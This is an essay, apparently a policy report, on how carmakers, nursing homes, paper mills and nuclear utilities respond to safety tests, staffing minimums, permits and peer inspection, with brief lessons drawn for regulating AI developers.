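Protection in the rear seats had similarly fallen behind protection in the front. When IIHS began the moderate overlap test in 1995, it put a single dummy in the driver's seat, and most vehicles earned a poor or marginal rating. Makers responded by strengthening cabins and adding airbags and better belts to the front seats. These belts tighten as a crash begins, then let out some webbing to reduce the force on the chest. By late 2022, every new vehicle earned a good rating, but fewer than half had such belts in the rear seats.

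The back seat used to be safer in this kind of crash, because most deaths came from the front of the cabin crumpling. But in vehicles from the 2007 model year onward, belted people in the back had a 46 percent higher risk of fatal injury than belted people in the front, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022). This ratio can rise simply because the front gets safer, so it doesn't show that back seats became more dangerous.

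IIHS added a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver. It then tested 15 small SUVs that had all earned good ratings in the original test. Two were rated good in the new one, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. The Tucson, the only good performer on the passenger's side in 2016, was now rated poor. The Escape was one of the two rated good, but the rating applied only to those built after May 2022, when Ford adjusted the rear belts. IIHS's *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test* reported that none of five small cars earned a good rating either.

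IIHS again tightened its awards in steps. In 2025 it required a good rating in the new test for Top Safety Pick+ and an acceptable one for the lower award, and in 2026 it required a good rating for both. Even so, 63 models had won awards by March 2026, up from 48 a year earlier, according to IIHS (2026). They included the Tucson and the Honda HR-V, both rated poor in 2022, and the Forester, which had been marginal. Some of the fixes were small, and IIHS reported that Hyundai's Palisade SUV went from acceptable to good after the company changed the rear belt buckles. But no minivan had won an award, although minivans are made mainly for families with children.

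Both rounds are evidence that companies will go beyond the legal minimum. Federal law required neither the small overlap improvements nor the new rear belts, but carmakers added them once ratings and awards rewarded them. Yet most made these improvements only for the seats where IIHS had put a dummy. Volvo's early crash tests and the Encore's evenly strong structure are exceptions, and they show that designing beyond the tests was feasible.

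### Why the repair was quick

Extending the test to the passenger's side took little work compared with developing the original. *Development of a frontal small overlap crashworthiness evaluation test* (Sherwood, Mueller and colleagues, 2013) describes 16 full-scale crashes that went into the original. For the passenger's side, IIHS kept the same speed and overlap and added an appendix to its written procedure. It also let automakers run the test themselves and send in the video and data, subject to occasional audits, so that it could rate more models than it had time to crash.

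The gap was also easy to show, because running the same crash test on each side of a car gives two measurements in inches, and IIHS published them with the model's name. IIHS could then change its criteria without a legislature or court, and the first official ratings came only 16 months after the 2016 study.

Choosing which side to hit at random would have been an even cheaper fix. Before the study, a spokesman said IIHS might do this, as it did when testing roof strength. A maker that doesn't know which side the barrier will hit has to strengthen both, and the tester still wrecks only one car.

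Finding the gaps took much longer than closing them. IIHS rated only the driver's side for five years and left the back seat out of its frontal test for 27 years. New designs also spread slowly. Six years after the small overlap test began, only 14 percent of registered vehicles had a good driver-side rating, according to IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019).

An AI regulator could copy much of this, since running a changed test on a model doesn't destroy it. But IIHS discovered the small overlap and back-seat problems by studying crashes that had already hurt people. That approach would work for common AI harms, such as bad medical advice from chatbots. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the regulator would have to look for gaps in its tests before anyone is hurt, as the IIHS engineers did when they took off the bumper covers.

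## Minimum staffing and published scores in nursing homes

American nursing homes report their staffing at every regular inspection, whereas outsiders can't see how a car company divides its engineers between projects. Researchers can therefore check whether a rule about one kind of nursing home work takes staff away from another, and can follow homes that were already doing more than a new rule required.

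US nursing homes employ, in descending order of training, registered nurses, licensed practical nurses and aides. Aides get 75 hours of training and do most of the hands-on care. A 1987 federal law requires a registered or practical nurse on duty at all times and a registered nurse for at least eight hours a day, but otherwise requires only "sufficient" staff. *The Impact of Minimum Quality Standard Regulations on Nursing Home Staffing* (Bowblis and Ghattas, 2016) reports that 40 states had set a minimum for total nursing time by 2004. The usual unit is hours per resident day, which is the total hours nurses and aides work in 24 hours divided by the number of residents. Under a minimum of 2.5, a home with 100 residents must provide 250 hours of work a day.

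### More aides, fewer support staff

These minimums often count an aide's hour the same as a registered nurse's, though it costs less, and don't count hours of cleaning or cooking at all. Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied what homes did when California and Ohio raised their minimums. They compared these homes with homes in other states and grouped homes by their staffing levels before the change.

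Nursing hours per resident rose by 5 percent on average. The ratio of professional nurses to aides fell, and homes cut indirect care staff, such as cleaners and kitchen workers.

The falling share of professional nurses is weak evidence of effort substitution, because hiring aides lowers that share even if no nurse leaves. In the quarter of homes with the lowest staffing, registered nurse hours rose. The loss of support staff is much stronger evidence, because work that didn't count toward the minimum fell while work that did count rose.

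Even so, care improved on some measures. Inspectors issued fewer citations for severe problems, and residents did better on certain conditions that need intensive nursing. The rule probably helped residents' health on balance. But a shortage of cleaners or cooks would show up in dirty rooms and bad food long before it affected anyone's medical record, so these measures could easily miss the harm.

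A minimum for total nursing time can either raise or lower registered nurse time. New Mexico and Vermont introduced such minimums in the early 2000s. Bowblis and Ghattas found that New Mexico homes below the new minimum cut registered nurse time by about 4 minutes per resident per day, compared with homes that already just met it, and relied on cheaper staff to reach the total. In Vermont, homes below the minimum added about 6 minutes of registered nurse time. Both results are only weakly significant, and the researchers don't know why the states differed.

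Elsewhere, most of the extra hours have come from less qualified staff. An earlier national study by Bowblis found that stricter minimums raised staffing mainly through aides. When California raised its minimum again in 2018, aides supplied about 9 of the 11 extra minutes per resident per day (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024, *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*). Those homes were doing what the law required, because California had added a separate minimum for aides.

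A March 2026 study of 22 states by Werner, Chen and colleagues (described by Penn LDI, a health economics institute) found that staffing mandates raised staffing with little effect on homes' finances or closures. The increase came from practical nurses and aides, not registered nurses. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, pointed out that the researchers had not checked whether homes offset the cost by cutting other departments, such as housekeeping. Chen and Grabowski's results suggest checking for such cuts.

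A state can close part of this gap by specifying the mix of staff as well as the total hours. Until 2022, Florida required 3.6 hours of care per resident day, including 2.5 from aides and 1 from licensed nurses (Peterson and Jester, 2025, *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes*). A home couldn't meet that rule with aides alone, though it could still cut other staff, such as cleaners. Similarly, an AI law that required a certain number of safety tests, without saying how skilled the testers must be, would let developers save money by using less skilled testers.

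### Mixed results for residents

Adding staff did not reliably improve residents' health. California's 1999 law raised the state's minimum from 2.7 to 3.2 hours, which left nearly three-quarters of homes below the new minimum. The economist Jordan Matsudaira found that these homes added staff but that other measures of quality didn't change. Chen and Grabowski found a more favourable result, but they also studied Ohio and used other states for comparison, while Matsudaira compared homes within California. Neither study found that residents' health got worse because staff had moved to the work the law counted.

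Park's 2007 dissertation, *The Effects of State Minimum Staffing Standards on Staffing, Quality of Care*, followed about 15,200 homes across the country from 1998 to 2001. It contains a fuller version of the analysis Park and Sally Stearns published in 2009. After states raised their minimums, homes used physical restraints less and inspectors found fewer deficiencies. Pressure sores, incontinence and contractures (joints that stiffen from lack of movement) did not change.

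Restraint use fell most, by about 2.5 percentage points, in nonprofit homes that were already above the minimum. Their total staffing hadn't changed, so extra staff can't explain the drop. In nonprofits that did have to add staff, restraint use fell by only 1.3 points. Park suggests that homes may have responded to the stricter standards in other ways, or to other reforms that states introduced at the same time. The homes with the least reason to respond improved most on something the minimum didn't cover, which fits neither effort substitution nor compliance as a ceiling.

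### Did well-staffed homes cut back?

Economic models differ on how high-quality firms respond when the law forces low-quality firms to improve. In some models that Bowblis and Ghattas review, the high-quality firms improve further so that customers can still tell them apart. In others, the quality gap narrows, and the best firms may even leave the market.

New Mexico and Vermont offer a good test because neither state had set a minimum for total nursing time before, and the new rules were unexpected. New Mexico's governor had vetoed a staffing bill in 1997, and Vermont's legislature was not considering one. Regulators in both states then acted on their own, and those in Vermont announced their proposal only four or five months before the rule took effect.

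New Mexico set its minimum at 2.5 hours and Vermont at 3.0. Of the 104 homes that stayed open throughout the study, 42 had been below the new minimum and 41 had been more than 10 percent above it. The other 21, which were at or no more than 10 percent above the minimum, served as the comparison group. Compared with those 21, the understaffed homes added about 19 minutes per resident per day, and the well-staffed homes cut about 18.

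This is the most direct support in these studies for the idea that compliance acts as a ceiling. But the well-staffed homes had been about 54 minutes above the minimum, and they gave up only a third of that margin. They also seem to have cut agency nurses before their own employees. Residents did not obviously suffer. The homes that cut back used fewer restraints afterwards, which surprised Bowblis and Ghattas.

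Some of this decline might have happened without any rule. Bowblis and Ghattas grouped homes by their earlier staffing, and some homes in the top group were probably there only temporarily, for example because they had many empty beds. Their staffing would have fallen back towards its usual level anyway, while staffing at homes with a temporary shortage would have risen. The researchers averaged each home's inspections over two and a half years, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When they compared the two states with Nebraska, Rhode Island, Utah and upstate New York, where no minimum had changed, the estimated cut among well-staffed homes shrank to about 13 minutes and was no longer statistically significant.

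A better check compares well-staffed homes in states that raised their minimums with those in states that didn't, because temporary highs should fade in both groups. Park's national data allow roughly this comparison and show a much smaller effect.

| Study | Homes already well staffed | Change per resident per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bowblis and Ghattas | More than 10% above the minimum, compared with homes just above it | 18 minutes less |
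| Bowblis and Ghattas | The same homes, compared with other states | 13 minutes less (not significant) |
| Park | For-profit homes above the minimum | 3 minutes less (weakly significant) |
| Park | Nonprofit homes above the minimum | No clear change |
| Chen and Grabowski | Best-staffed quarter | Fewer aide hours |

Part of the difference arises because the studies counted different homes. Park's group includes homes barely above the minimum, which had little room to cut. Park also notes that a new Medicare payment system, introduced in 1998, was pressing homes to save money. Still, the results of all three studies are in the same direction, at least for for-profit homes. Nonprofits made up nearly half of the well-staffed group in New Mexico and Vermont, so ownership alone is unlikely to explain why the cut there was so much larger.

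Bowblis has since offered a legal explanation. When residents sue for negligence, courts often ask whether a home's care was "usual and customary", and a state minimum can become the standard for judging that. California's regulations even link the two by requiring homes to employ "sufficient nursing staff" to provide the minimum. In *The Need for an Economically Feasible Nursing Home Staffing Regulation* (Bowblis, 2022), he writes that after a new or stricter minimum takes effect, staffing at most homes converges towards a level slightly above it.

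The estimates don't support a claim that strong. A cut of 3 to 18 minutes moved homes towards the minimum but left many far from it. Some states' homes have also stayed far above a low minimum for years. Park converted each state's rules into a single figure for a 100-bed home, and Montana's came to 1.2 hours. Montana homes of about that size averaged 3.1 hours in every year from 1998 to 2001. Connecticut's figure was just under 2 hours, and its homes averaged about 3.2. Perhaps nobody takes a minimum that low as a guide to good care. Homes may be more tempted to treat the minimum as a target when it is close to what they already provide, but even then the average doesn't always fall. Bowblis and Brunt's percentages imply that California's homes averaged about 3.8 hours before the minimum rose to 3.5, and the average then went up.

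Many other homes never reached the minimum. Park calculates that only 24 percent of mid-sized California homes met the state's standard in 2001, and in Arkansas, which had just raised its standard, 4 percent did. Nationally, about 84 percent of nonprofit homes complied over the four years, compared with 62 percent of for-profit homes. Some of the homes that fell short may have had exemptions that Park couldn't see. But where enforcement is this weak, the immediate problem is that firms neglect even the work the rules cover.

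### Between inspections

Most of the staffing figures in these studies come from homes' own reports at inspections, when homes may not be typical. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a working paper on American nursing homes, found strong improvements in several core areas of care around an inspection, nearly all of which disappeared as soon as it was over. Inspections come every 9 to 15 months, so a home can guess when the next one is due.

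The reported staffing levels therefore probably overstate the homes' usual staffing. Comparisons between homes are more reliable, because the inspection ratings still predicted which homes were better, even though they didn't show well how good any home was on an ordinary day. For the same reason, a rule that applies all year may in practice cover only the weeks when someone checks. The rest of the year then becomes an uncovered dimension, even though the law specifies the work.

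### Care that the published scores left out

In 2002, the US government began publishing scores for individual nursing homes under its Nursing Home Quality Initiative. The scores covered selected measures, such as pain and the use of physical restraints. Families could use the scores to compare homes on these measures, but not on other parts of care.

Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after publication began, reported measures of quality improved and unreported ones got worse. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut staff or other resources related to quality. The most likely explanation is that roughly the same staff spent their time differently, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers would if their pay depended on test scores. Homes had a reason to make this change because demand for places had begun to respond to the published scores.

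Lu's finding is closer to pure effort substitution than anything in the staffing studies, because results worsened in unreported care with no sign that total resources had shrunk. Chen and Grabowski found that homes employed fewer support staff, but could not tell whether residents were worse off as a result.

In a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit homes responded to published scores as strongly as for-profit homes did, improving on what the scores disclosed and getting worse on what they disclosed less. Park, by contrast, found that only for-profit homes above the staffing minimum cut back. A nonprofit may be reluctant to save money on care but still want its staff to work on whatever families can see.

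*Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (Werner, Konetzka and Kruse, 2009) compared trends in reported and unreported care before and after nursing homes' scores were published, looking at patients who were recovering there after a hospital stay. Both kinds of care improved overall. Unreported care improved most in homes that scored well or had raised their scores a lot, but stayed the same or got worse in low-scoring homes.

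Lu's conclusion and theirs can both be right, partly because the studies used different measures and partly because an average hides differences between homes. Suppose unreported care improves by 4 points in strong homes and falls by 2 in weak ones. If half the homes are strong, the average rises by 1 point. If only a quarter are strong, it falls by half a point, even though the change within each group is the same.

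The type of care matters too. Getting a patient out of bed more often might improve a published walking score and also prevent problems that no published score measures. Filling in a pain assessment for every resident has no such side benefit and takes time from other work. Strong homes may also have had enough spare staff to improve all their care, while weak homes had to choose what to improve. But the pattern Werner and colleagues found doesn't prove that publishing scores caused the wider improvement in strong homes. A good new manager would probably improve both reported and unreported care, even without published scores.

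Homes might also have raised their scores through false reporting. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of ratings based on homes' own reports, calls this a strong possibility but has no direct evidence of it. False reporting could explain some of the improvement in Lu's reported measures, but not why the unreported ones got worse.

Lu's results can't show whether homes stop improving once they meet a legal minimum, because a published score doesn't set one. A score, like a crash rating, also gives nearly every home a reason to shift effort towards the measured work, while a minimum gives that reason mainly to the homes below it. Lu's findings therefore probably overstate how much uncovered care would suffer under a legal minimum that most homes already meet. They are a better guide to homes below the minimum, where the threat of a fine could pull staff away from other work at least as strongly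 as the hope of attracting more residents does under published scores.

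## Paper mills that pollute less than the law allows

American paper mills for years kept a much larger margin than the one well-staffed nursing homes seem to have partly given up when a new minimum arrived. *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2008) followed 251 large mills in 28 states from 1990 to 2004, with a gap in 1997. Each mill has a permit that limits what it may discharge into rivers and coastal waters. The study covers the limits on suspended solids, which are particles in the water, and on biochemical oxygen demand, which measures the organic waste that uses up a river's oxygen as it rots.

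On average, the mills discharged 38 percent of the oxygen demand and 31 percent of the solids that their permits allowed. Even a mill at the 90th percentile discharged only about 75 percent of its limit for oxygen demand and 62 percent for solids. About 1 percent of mills broke a limit in an average month. Average discharges fell over the period. If firms aimed only to comply, most mills would have been much closer to their limits, or would at least have moved towards them.

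The mills measure their own discharges. Employees who falsify these reports can go to jail, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign that the figures changed when an inspector was present, a concern raised by the nursing homes' inspection-week figures.

### A fine on another mill

State regulators issued only 39 fines for these pollutants in 14 years, and half were for $9,000 or less. Yet after a state fined one mill, the other mills in that state cut their discharges by an average of 2.4 percent of the permit limit over the next year. Because they were already so far below the limit, this reduced their actual discharges by about 6 percent for oxygen demand and 8 percent for solids.

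Most of the reduction came from mills that were already complying. Both the cleanest and the dirtiest mills reduced their discharges, though the dirtier ones cut more. When Shimshack and Ward shuffled the fines randomly among mills, the effect disappeared, so a general trend is unlikely to explain it. In an earlier paper, *Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, they found that one fine cut a state's violation rate by about two-thirds the following year.

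A mill discharging 38 percent of its limit can still have reason to worry when another mill is fined, because mills don't fully control their discharges. They clean their water, often in outdoor basins, with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature and acidity. About half of the violations for oxygen demand came from mills that typically discharged less than half of what they were allowed.

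Shimshack and Ward therefore assume that a mill weighs the cost of cleaning up a little more against

P × F′(z)

where z is the discharge that the mill aims for and P is the chance that the state will punish a violation. F′(z) is how much a slightly higher target would add to the expected penalty if punishment were certain. A fine on another mill raises the mill's estimate of P. If its discharges are erratic, F′(z) is above zero even when z is well below the limit, so the mill has a reason to cut further.

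Suppose a mill's monthly discharges follow a bell curve around its target, with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the limit. If the mill aims for 90 percent of the limit, it will exceed the limit in about 3 months out of 10. If it aims for 60 percent, it will exceed the limit about once in 44 months, and at 40 percent, about once in 60 years. Some mills have very high discharges more often than a bell curve implies, which justifies aiming even lower.

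But fear of fines explains only part of the gap. A recent fine lowered the average mill's discharges by 2.4 points, while the average mill was about 62 points below its limit for oxygen demand. Shimshack and Ward did not try to explain why discharges stay so low in ordinary years.

### Fourteen mills in four countries

Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton (2003), in *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance*, looked for the reasons by interviewing managers. They studied 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, and the US states of Washington and Georgia. In some places they took every available mill, and elsewhere they deliberately included a few with very good or mediocre reputations. The sample therefore isn't random, but the nine mills whose discharges they could compare with permits averaged 38 percent of the limit for oxygen demand and 36 percent for solids, close to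 what Shimshack and Ward found in a far larger group.

American regulators had a reputation for being stricter and quicker to punish, but American mills were no cleaner on average than the others. A mill's permit limit also did not predict its discharges well. Mills in the same jurisdiction differed as much from each other as from mills abroad.

Kagan and colleagues describe three "licences" a mill needs. The regulatory licence is its permits, the economic licence is the return its owners and lenders expect, and the social licence is what neighbours, campaigners and customers will put up with. Regulation caused the largest cuts in pollution, because it made mills buy expensive treatment plants and change how they bleached pulp. It also implicitly assured them that their competitors would have to spend the same money. Social pressure and management attitudes explained more of the remaining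 differences between mills.

Two mills in Washington state, which the researchers call TS and JF, show how this worked. The same regulators oversaw both. TS stood on a city waterfront, in view of office workers and several environmental groups, and its environmental manager met those groups two or three times a month. JF was the main employer in a small, remote town. The oxygen demand of TS's discharge was about a quarter of JF's, even after an adjustment for an older, dirtier process JF used for part of its production.

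Before analysing the pollution data, the researchers also sorted the mills by how committed their managers were to the environment. Mills with more committed managers discharged less pollution, with a correlation of 0.76 for oxygen demand. But the mills with the most committed managers also tended to have parent companies that had been more profitable a few years earlier, so money may explain part of the difference. There were too few mills for the researchers to separate the effects of commitment and money statistically.

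The economic licence also limited how far a leading mill could cut pollution. One Canadian mill invested a billion dollars in new facilities and bleached its pulp without chlorine. But the paper was cream-coloured and cost more to make, and customers wouldn't pay enough for it, so the mill went back to using some chlorine.

### Which reasons reach beyond the permit

A mill that discharges less than its permit allows is doing more than the law requires about the pollution the permit covers. Whether it also does more about other pollution depends on why it is below the limit.

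Of the reasons for a mill to pollute less than the law allows, leaving a margin for bad months applies most narrowly, because a mill needs that margin only where it could be fined. Similarly, an AI developer that aims well above the pass mark in a compulsory test, in case the testers have a bad day, doesn't have that reason to do more of the safety work that nobody tests.

Equipment can make a mill over-comply by accident, because a mill can't buy only part of a treatment plant. British Columbia's coastal mills didn't have to install biological treatment until the 1990s, about two decades after American mills, so they had newer equipment and, on average, lower discharges. But equipment doesn't fully explain over-compliance. If equipment alone produced the margin, further cuts would cost almost nothing, and Shimshack and Ward cite a statistical test by McClelland and Horowitz that rejected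 this. Mills also changed their discharges within a year of a fine, so they must have been adjusting how they ran the plant. New equipment helps with pollutants the rules don't cover only if it happens to remove them too.

Joint reduction is more promising. Biological treatment removes solids along with organic waste, which is measured by its oxygen demand. After a fine, mills at greater risk of breaking their limit for oxygen demand cut both pollutants more, while the risk of breaking the limit for solids made no detectable difference. The fall in solids was therefore probably at least partly a side effect of treating organic waste. The permits limited both pollutants, but the treatment would have removed solids even without a limit on them. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's favourable case, in which work on one task makes the other easier.

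But these side effects extend only as far as the shared process. Kagan and colleagues cite US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) figures for 244 American pulp mills in 1998 and 1999. Of these mills, 4.3 percent were in significant breach of the clean-water rules and 21 percent of the clean-air rules, so complying with the first evidently didn't guarantee complying with the second. According to Gray and Shadbegian's *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance* (2015), the EPA issued its first rule covering air and water together for this industry in 1998.

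Concern for its local reputation can lead a mill to control pollution that its permit doesn't cover, but mainly pollution that people can see or smell. When a pipe burst at TS and treated waste water foamed up in the bay, the mill shut down, put a floating barrier around the foam and phoned the regulators and the community. Its manager explained that everyone was going to see the foam. Customers can also press mills to cut invisible pollution once they have heard of it. A mill in Georgia that made pulp for nappies cut its chlorinated compounds because European buyers were worried about dioxin, a toxic by-product of chlorine bleaching.

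These compounds come closest to showing how mills handle pollution the rules don't cover, because American permits at the time set no numerical limit for them. British Columbia had told its mills to eliminate them by the end of 2002. The table gives Kagan and colleagues' averages for 1998 and 1999, in kilograms per ton of pulp.

| Place | Chlorinated compounds at each mill |
|---|---|
| British Columbia | 0.31, 0.46, 0.58, 0.60 |
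| United States | 0.10, 0.34, 0.91, 3.49 |

The Canadian mills had similar figures, while the American mills included both the cleanest and the dirtiest in the sample. The cleanest was the Georgia mill with the worried customers. The dirtiest was JF, whose older process makes the comparison unfair. But the mill at 0.91 was TS, which was among the best in the sample on oxygen demand and had some of the most committed managers. Eight mills are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that a mill's good record on the pollution the rules cover is a poor guide to its record on the pollution they don't.

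Kagan and colleagues couldn't measure how strong social pressure is in general and relied on interviews, in which managers may have exaggerated their concern for the neighbours. A mill in New Zealand responded to a Greenpeace campaign with court injunctions and its own publicity campaign. A review, *Environmental Regulation in the Pulp and Paper Industry* (2025), concludes that community pressure, certification and self-regulation have had relatively modest effects on the industry. It gives more credit to long-term targets that left mills plenty of time to comply and helped bring about new bleaching methods.

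That fits the remaining reason, which is that mills expect the rules to tighten. Kagan and colleagues were struck by how many of the major investments were made in anticipation of a rule that regulators had not yet imposed. A mill that expects a limit on a new pollutant may start work on it years early, so this motive can lead mills to address pollutants that their current permits don't cover. But it applies only to pollutants that managers expect the next rule to name, and it weakens if they stop expecting that rule. AI companies may have the same motive for some of the promises they make beyond current law.

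### Holding back before a rule arrives

Expecting a rule can also make the best firm do less. *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) models two firms, one of which sells a better product. If the regulator sets the minimum first, both firms improve their products, even though the minimum binds only the weaker one. The better firm improves to stay distinct, because customers compare prices more closely when the products are alike. The quality gap still narrows, so prices and the industry's profits fall while total welfare rises, according to Lutz and colleagues' 1998 working paper.

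A legislature may promise a rule before the regulator writes it. The higher-quality firm can then move first by investing in a level of quality that it can't easily change. The regulator observes that level and sets the minimum that is best for society given the firm's choice. The lower-quality firm then meets the minimum, and the two firms compete on price. Lutz and colleagues show that the minimum is weaker, and welfare lower, than if the regulator had moved first.

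A simple numerical example shows how. The value customers place on quality is spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and each customer buys one unit or none. Each firm pays an upfront cost equal to half the square of its quality. The regulator wants to keep both firms in the market, so it can't set a minimum that would make the weaker firm lose money. All figures are in thousandths.

| Sequence | Better firm's quality | Weaker firm's quality | Better firm's profit | Total welfare |
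|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 253 | 48 | 24.4 | 69.2 |
| Regulator moves first | 264 | 96 | 15.9 | 74.1 |
| Better firm moves first | 243 | 94 | 16.1 | 71.3 |

By choosing 243 instead of 264, the better firm competes more closely with the weaker one and pushes the weaker firm's price down. The weaker firm can then afford less quality, so the regulator has to set a slightly lower minimum. The better firm gains only about 1 percent in profit, but society loses more than half of what the rule would have achieved, though the result is still better than having no rule. Most of that loss comes from the better firm's lower quality, since the minimum barely changes.

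The argument assumes that customers can see quality and will pay for it, so it describes pulp mills poorly. It also assumes that the leader has made a commitment it can't reverse. A car maker that has built a production line has made such a commitment, but an AI developer can add safety tests in a few weeks, so a regulator has less reason to treat its current practice as fixed. The leader would have a stronger incentive to hold back if the regulator wrote the leader's current practice into the rule, because anything extra it did would then become compulsory for its rivals and narrow its lead.

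Some companies that do more than the law requires want the law tightened. *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Lyon, *Regulation*, 2003) describes one, the chemical company DuPont. In 1987, an international agreement called for production of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, to fall by half by 1999. The next year, DuPont volunteered to stop making them altogether by 1999, and in 1990 governments tightened the agreement to a complete phase-out by 2000. Many people credited DuPont's promise with persuading the governments. DuPont was well ahead in developing substitutes, so the tighter rule hurt its rivals more and opened up a more profitable market.

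The model and the DuPont case differ partly in what the regulator knows. In the model, the regulator already knows what quality costs, so the leader's choice changes only the outcome of competition. Governments learned from DuPont's promise that a phase-out was cheaper than they had thought. Such a signal can also hurt the firm that sends it. The Erb Institute's *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are "Green"?* describes later work by Lyon and Maxwell, who found that regulators with discretion may demand more from firms that have shown they can do more. A firm that expects this has a reason to hide what it can do. A rule that sets the same requirement for every firm removes that reason, but a leader without DuPont's head start may still prefer to hold back until regulators have set the minimum.

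## Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

American nuclear plants in the 1970s had far more detailed rules than paper mills. Both the plants' operators and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, focused much of their attention on compliance. The accident at Three Mile Island showed how much the rules had left out.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. When emergency pumps began adding water, the operators thought the system was too full and cut the flow. Part of the core melted, though very little radiation reached the public.

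President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. The commission concluded that rules as long and complex as the NRC's can make plants less safe, because everyone puts so much effort into complying. "The satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety," it wrote.

The NRC applied its strict requirements to equipment it classed as "safety-related" and exempted most other equipment. The relief valve that failed at Three Mile Island was not in that class because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and the second valve was left out because it had the relief valve in front of it.

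### What the rules left out

Training at Three Mile Island met the NRC's standard, and the plant's candidates scored above the national average on the NRC's licensing exams. But the training prepared them mainly for normal operation, not for serious accidents. The control room was also badly designed for emergencies. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

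The industry was also poor at learning from earlier incidents. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency water. That reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so it escaped serious damage. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned colleagues in a memo that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, and urged them to send operators clear instructions. They had sent no new instructions when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later.

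GAO's *Three Mile Island*, in which Congress's audit agency reviewed eight investigations, found that the NRC had known about many of these weaknesses for some time but hadn't considered most of them important, given how it licensed reactors.

All this is good evidence that people mistook compliance for safety. It's weaker evidence that utilities shifted effort from training to compliance, because nobody had measured how much work they put into training before the rules multiplied. They may have neglected it all along. The Kemeny Commission still wanted strict standards from the NRC, but it also wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

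### Inspectors from other plants

Two months later, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, came from the US Navy's reactor programme. INPO has no legal power over its members. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO got its members to do more than the law required.

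Every two years, an INPO team of about 20 inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the site and a week or two writing their report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at training, maintenance and how the plant learned from past incidents, so they covered much of what the old rules had left out. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to tick boxes.

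The plant then had to say how it would fix each problem. INPO checked on the progress of the weakest plants and arranged for other plants to help them. It also shared useful lessons with the whole industry, without naming the plant they came from.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it immediately. At dinner, INPO congratulated only the sites with a 1, an honour that a former nuclear executive compared to an Academy Award.

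About 40 percent of sites had the top grade of 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or 4. A plant with a 2 already met INPO's expectations in most respects, but its chief executive still had a reason to want a better grade. A legal minimum gives a plant no reason to improve once it complies. But a plant with a 1 could not earn a higher grade, so the grades only gave it a reason to keep the one it had.

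The meetings seem to have changed what executives focused on. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was going on at the company's two Cook reactors, but knew less about Conesville 4 and 5, two of its coal-fired units.

Insurance added financial pressure. Utilities insure their nuclear plants against damage through a company they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges lower premiums for sites with top INPO grades. The insurer's staff may look at the grades in INPO's office but may not take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover anyway. No utility had tried this by 2011.

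INPO's authority also depended on the NRC. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. More than two years of peer pressure, through letters, meetings and extra inspections, didn't fix the problems. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant in 1987, and an INPO panel then condemned the company's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs, and other utilities began to take INPO more seriously.

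### Why the utilities cooperated

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives the best-known explanation of why utilities accepted all this. A serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against every plant, so each utility had a stake in how the worst-run plant operated. Rees writes that before 1979 each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

The utilities also had little to lose by helping each other. Most had a monopoly in their own area, and state regulators set their prices, so a utility didn't lose customers by lending its best engineers to another utility's plant.

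Devanney, a critic of the NRC, adds a financial motive. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner had to contribute towards the damages if one reactor had a large accident, so the utilities were insuring each other. But in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor for each accident, so the fear of losing public permission to operate was probably a much stronger motive.

Oil companies had less reason to cooperate because they competed with each other and guarded their technology. Their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, wrote safety standards that the government often adopted as regulations, but it also lobbied against stricter rules. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet.

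The oil company BP also rewarded the kind of safety its managers could most easily measure. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999, but in 2005 old and unsafe equipment at its Texas City refinery contributed to an explosion that killed 15 people. Investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding slips and sprains, rather than the prevention of major accidents. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers, but BP had also cut the refinery's budget, so not all the effort missing from preventing major accidents had shifted to preventing injuries.

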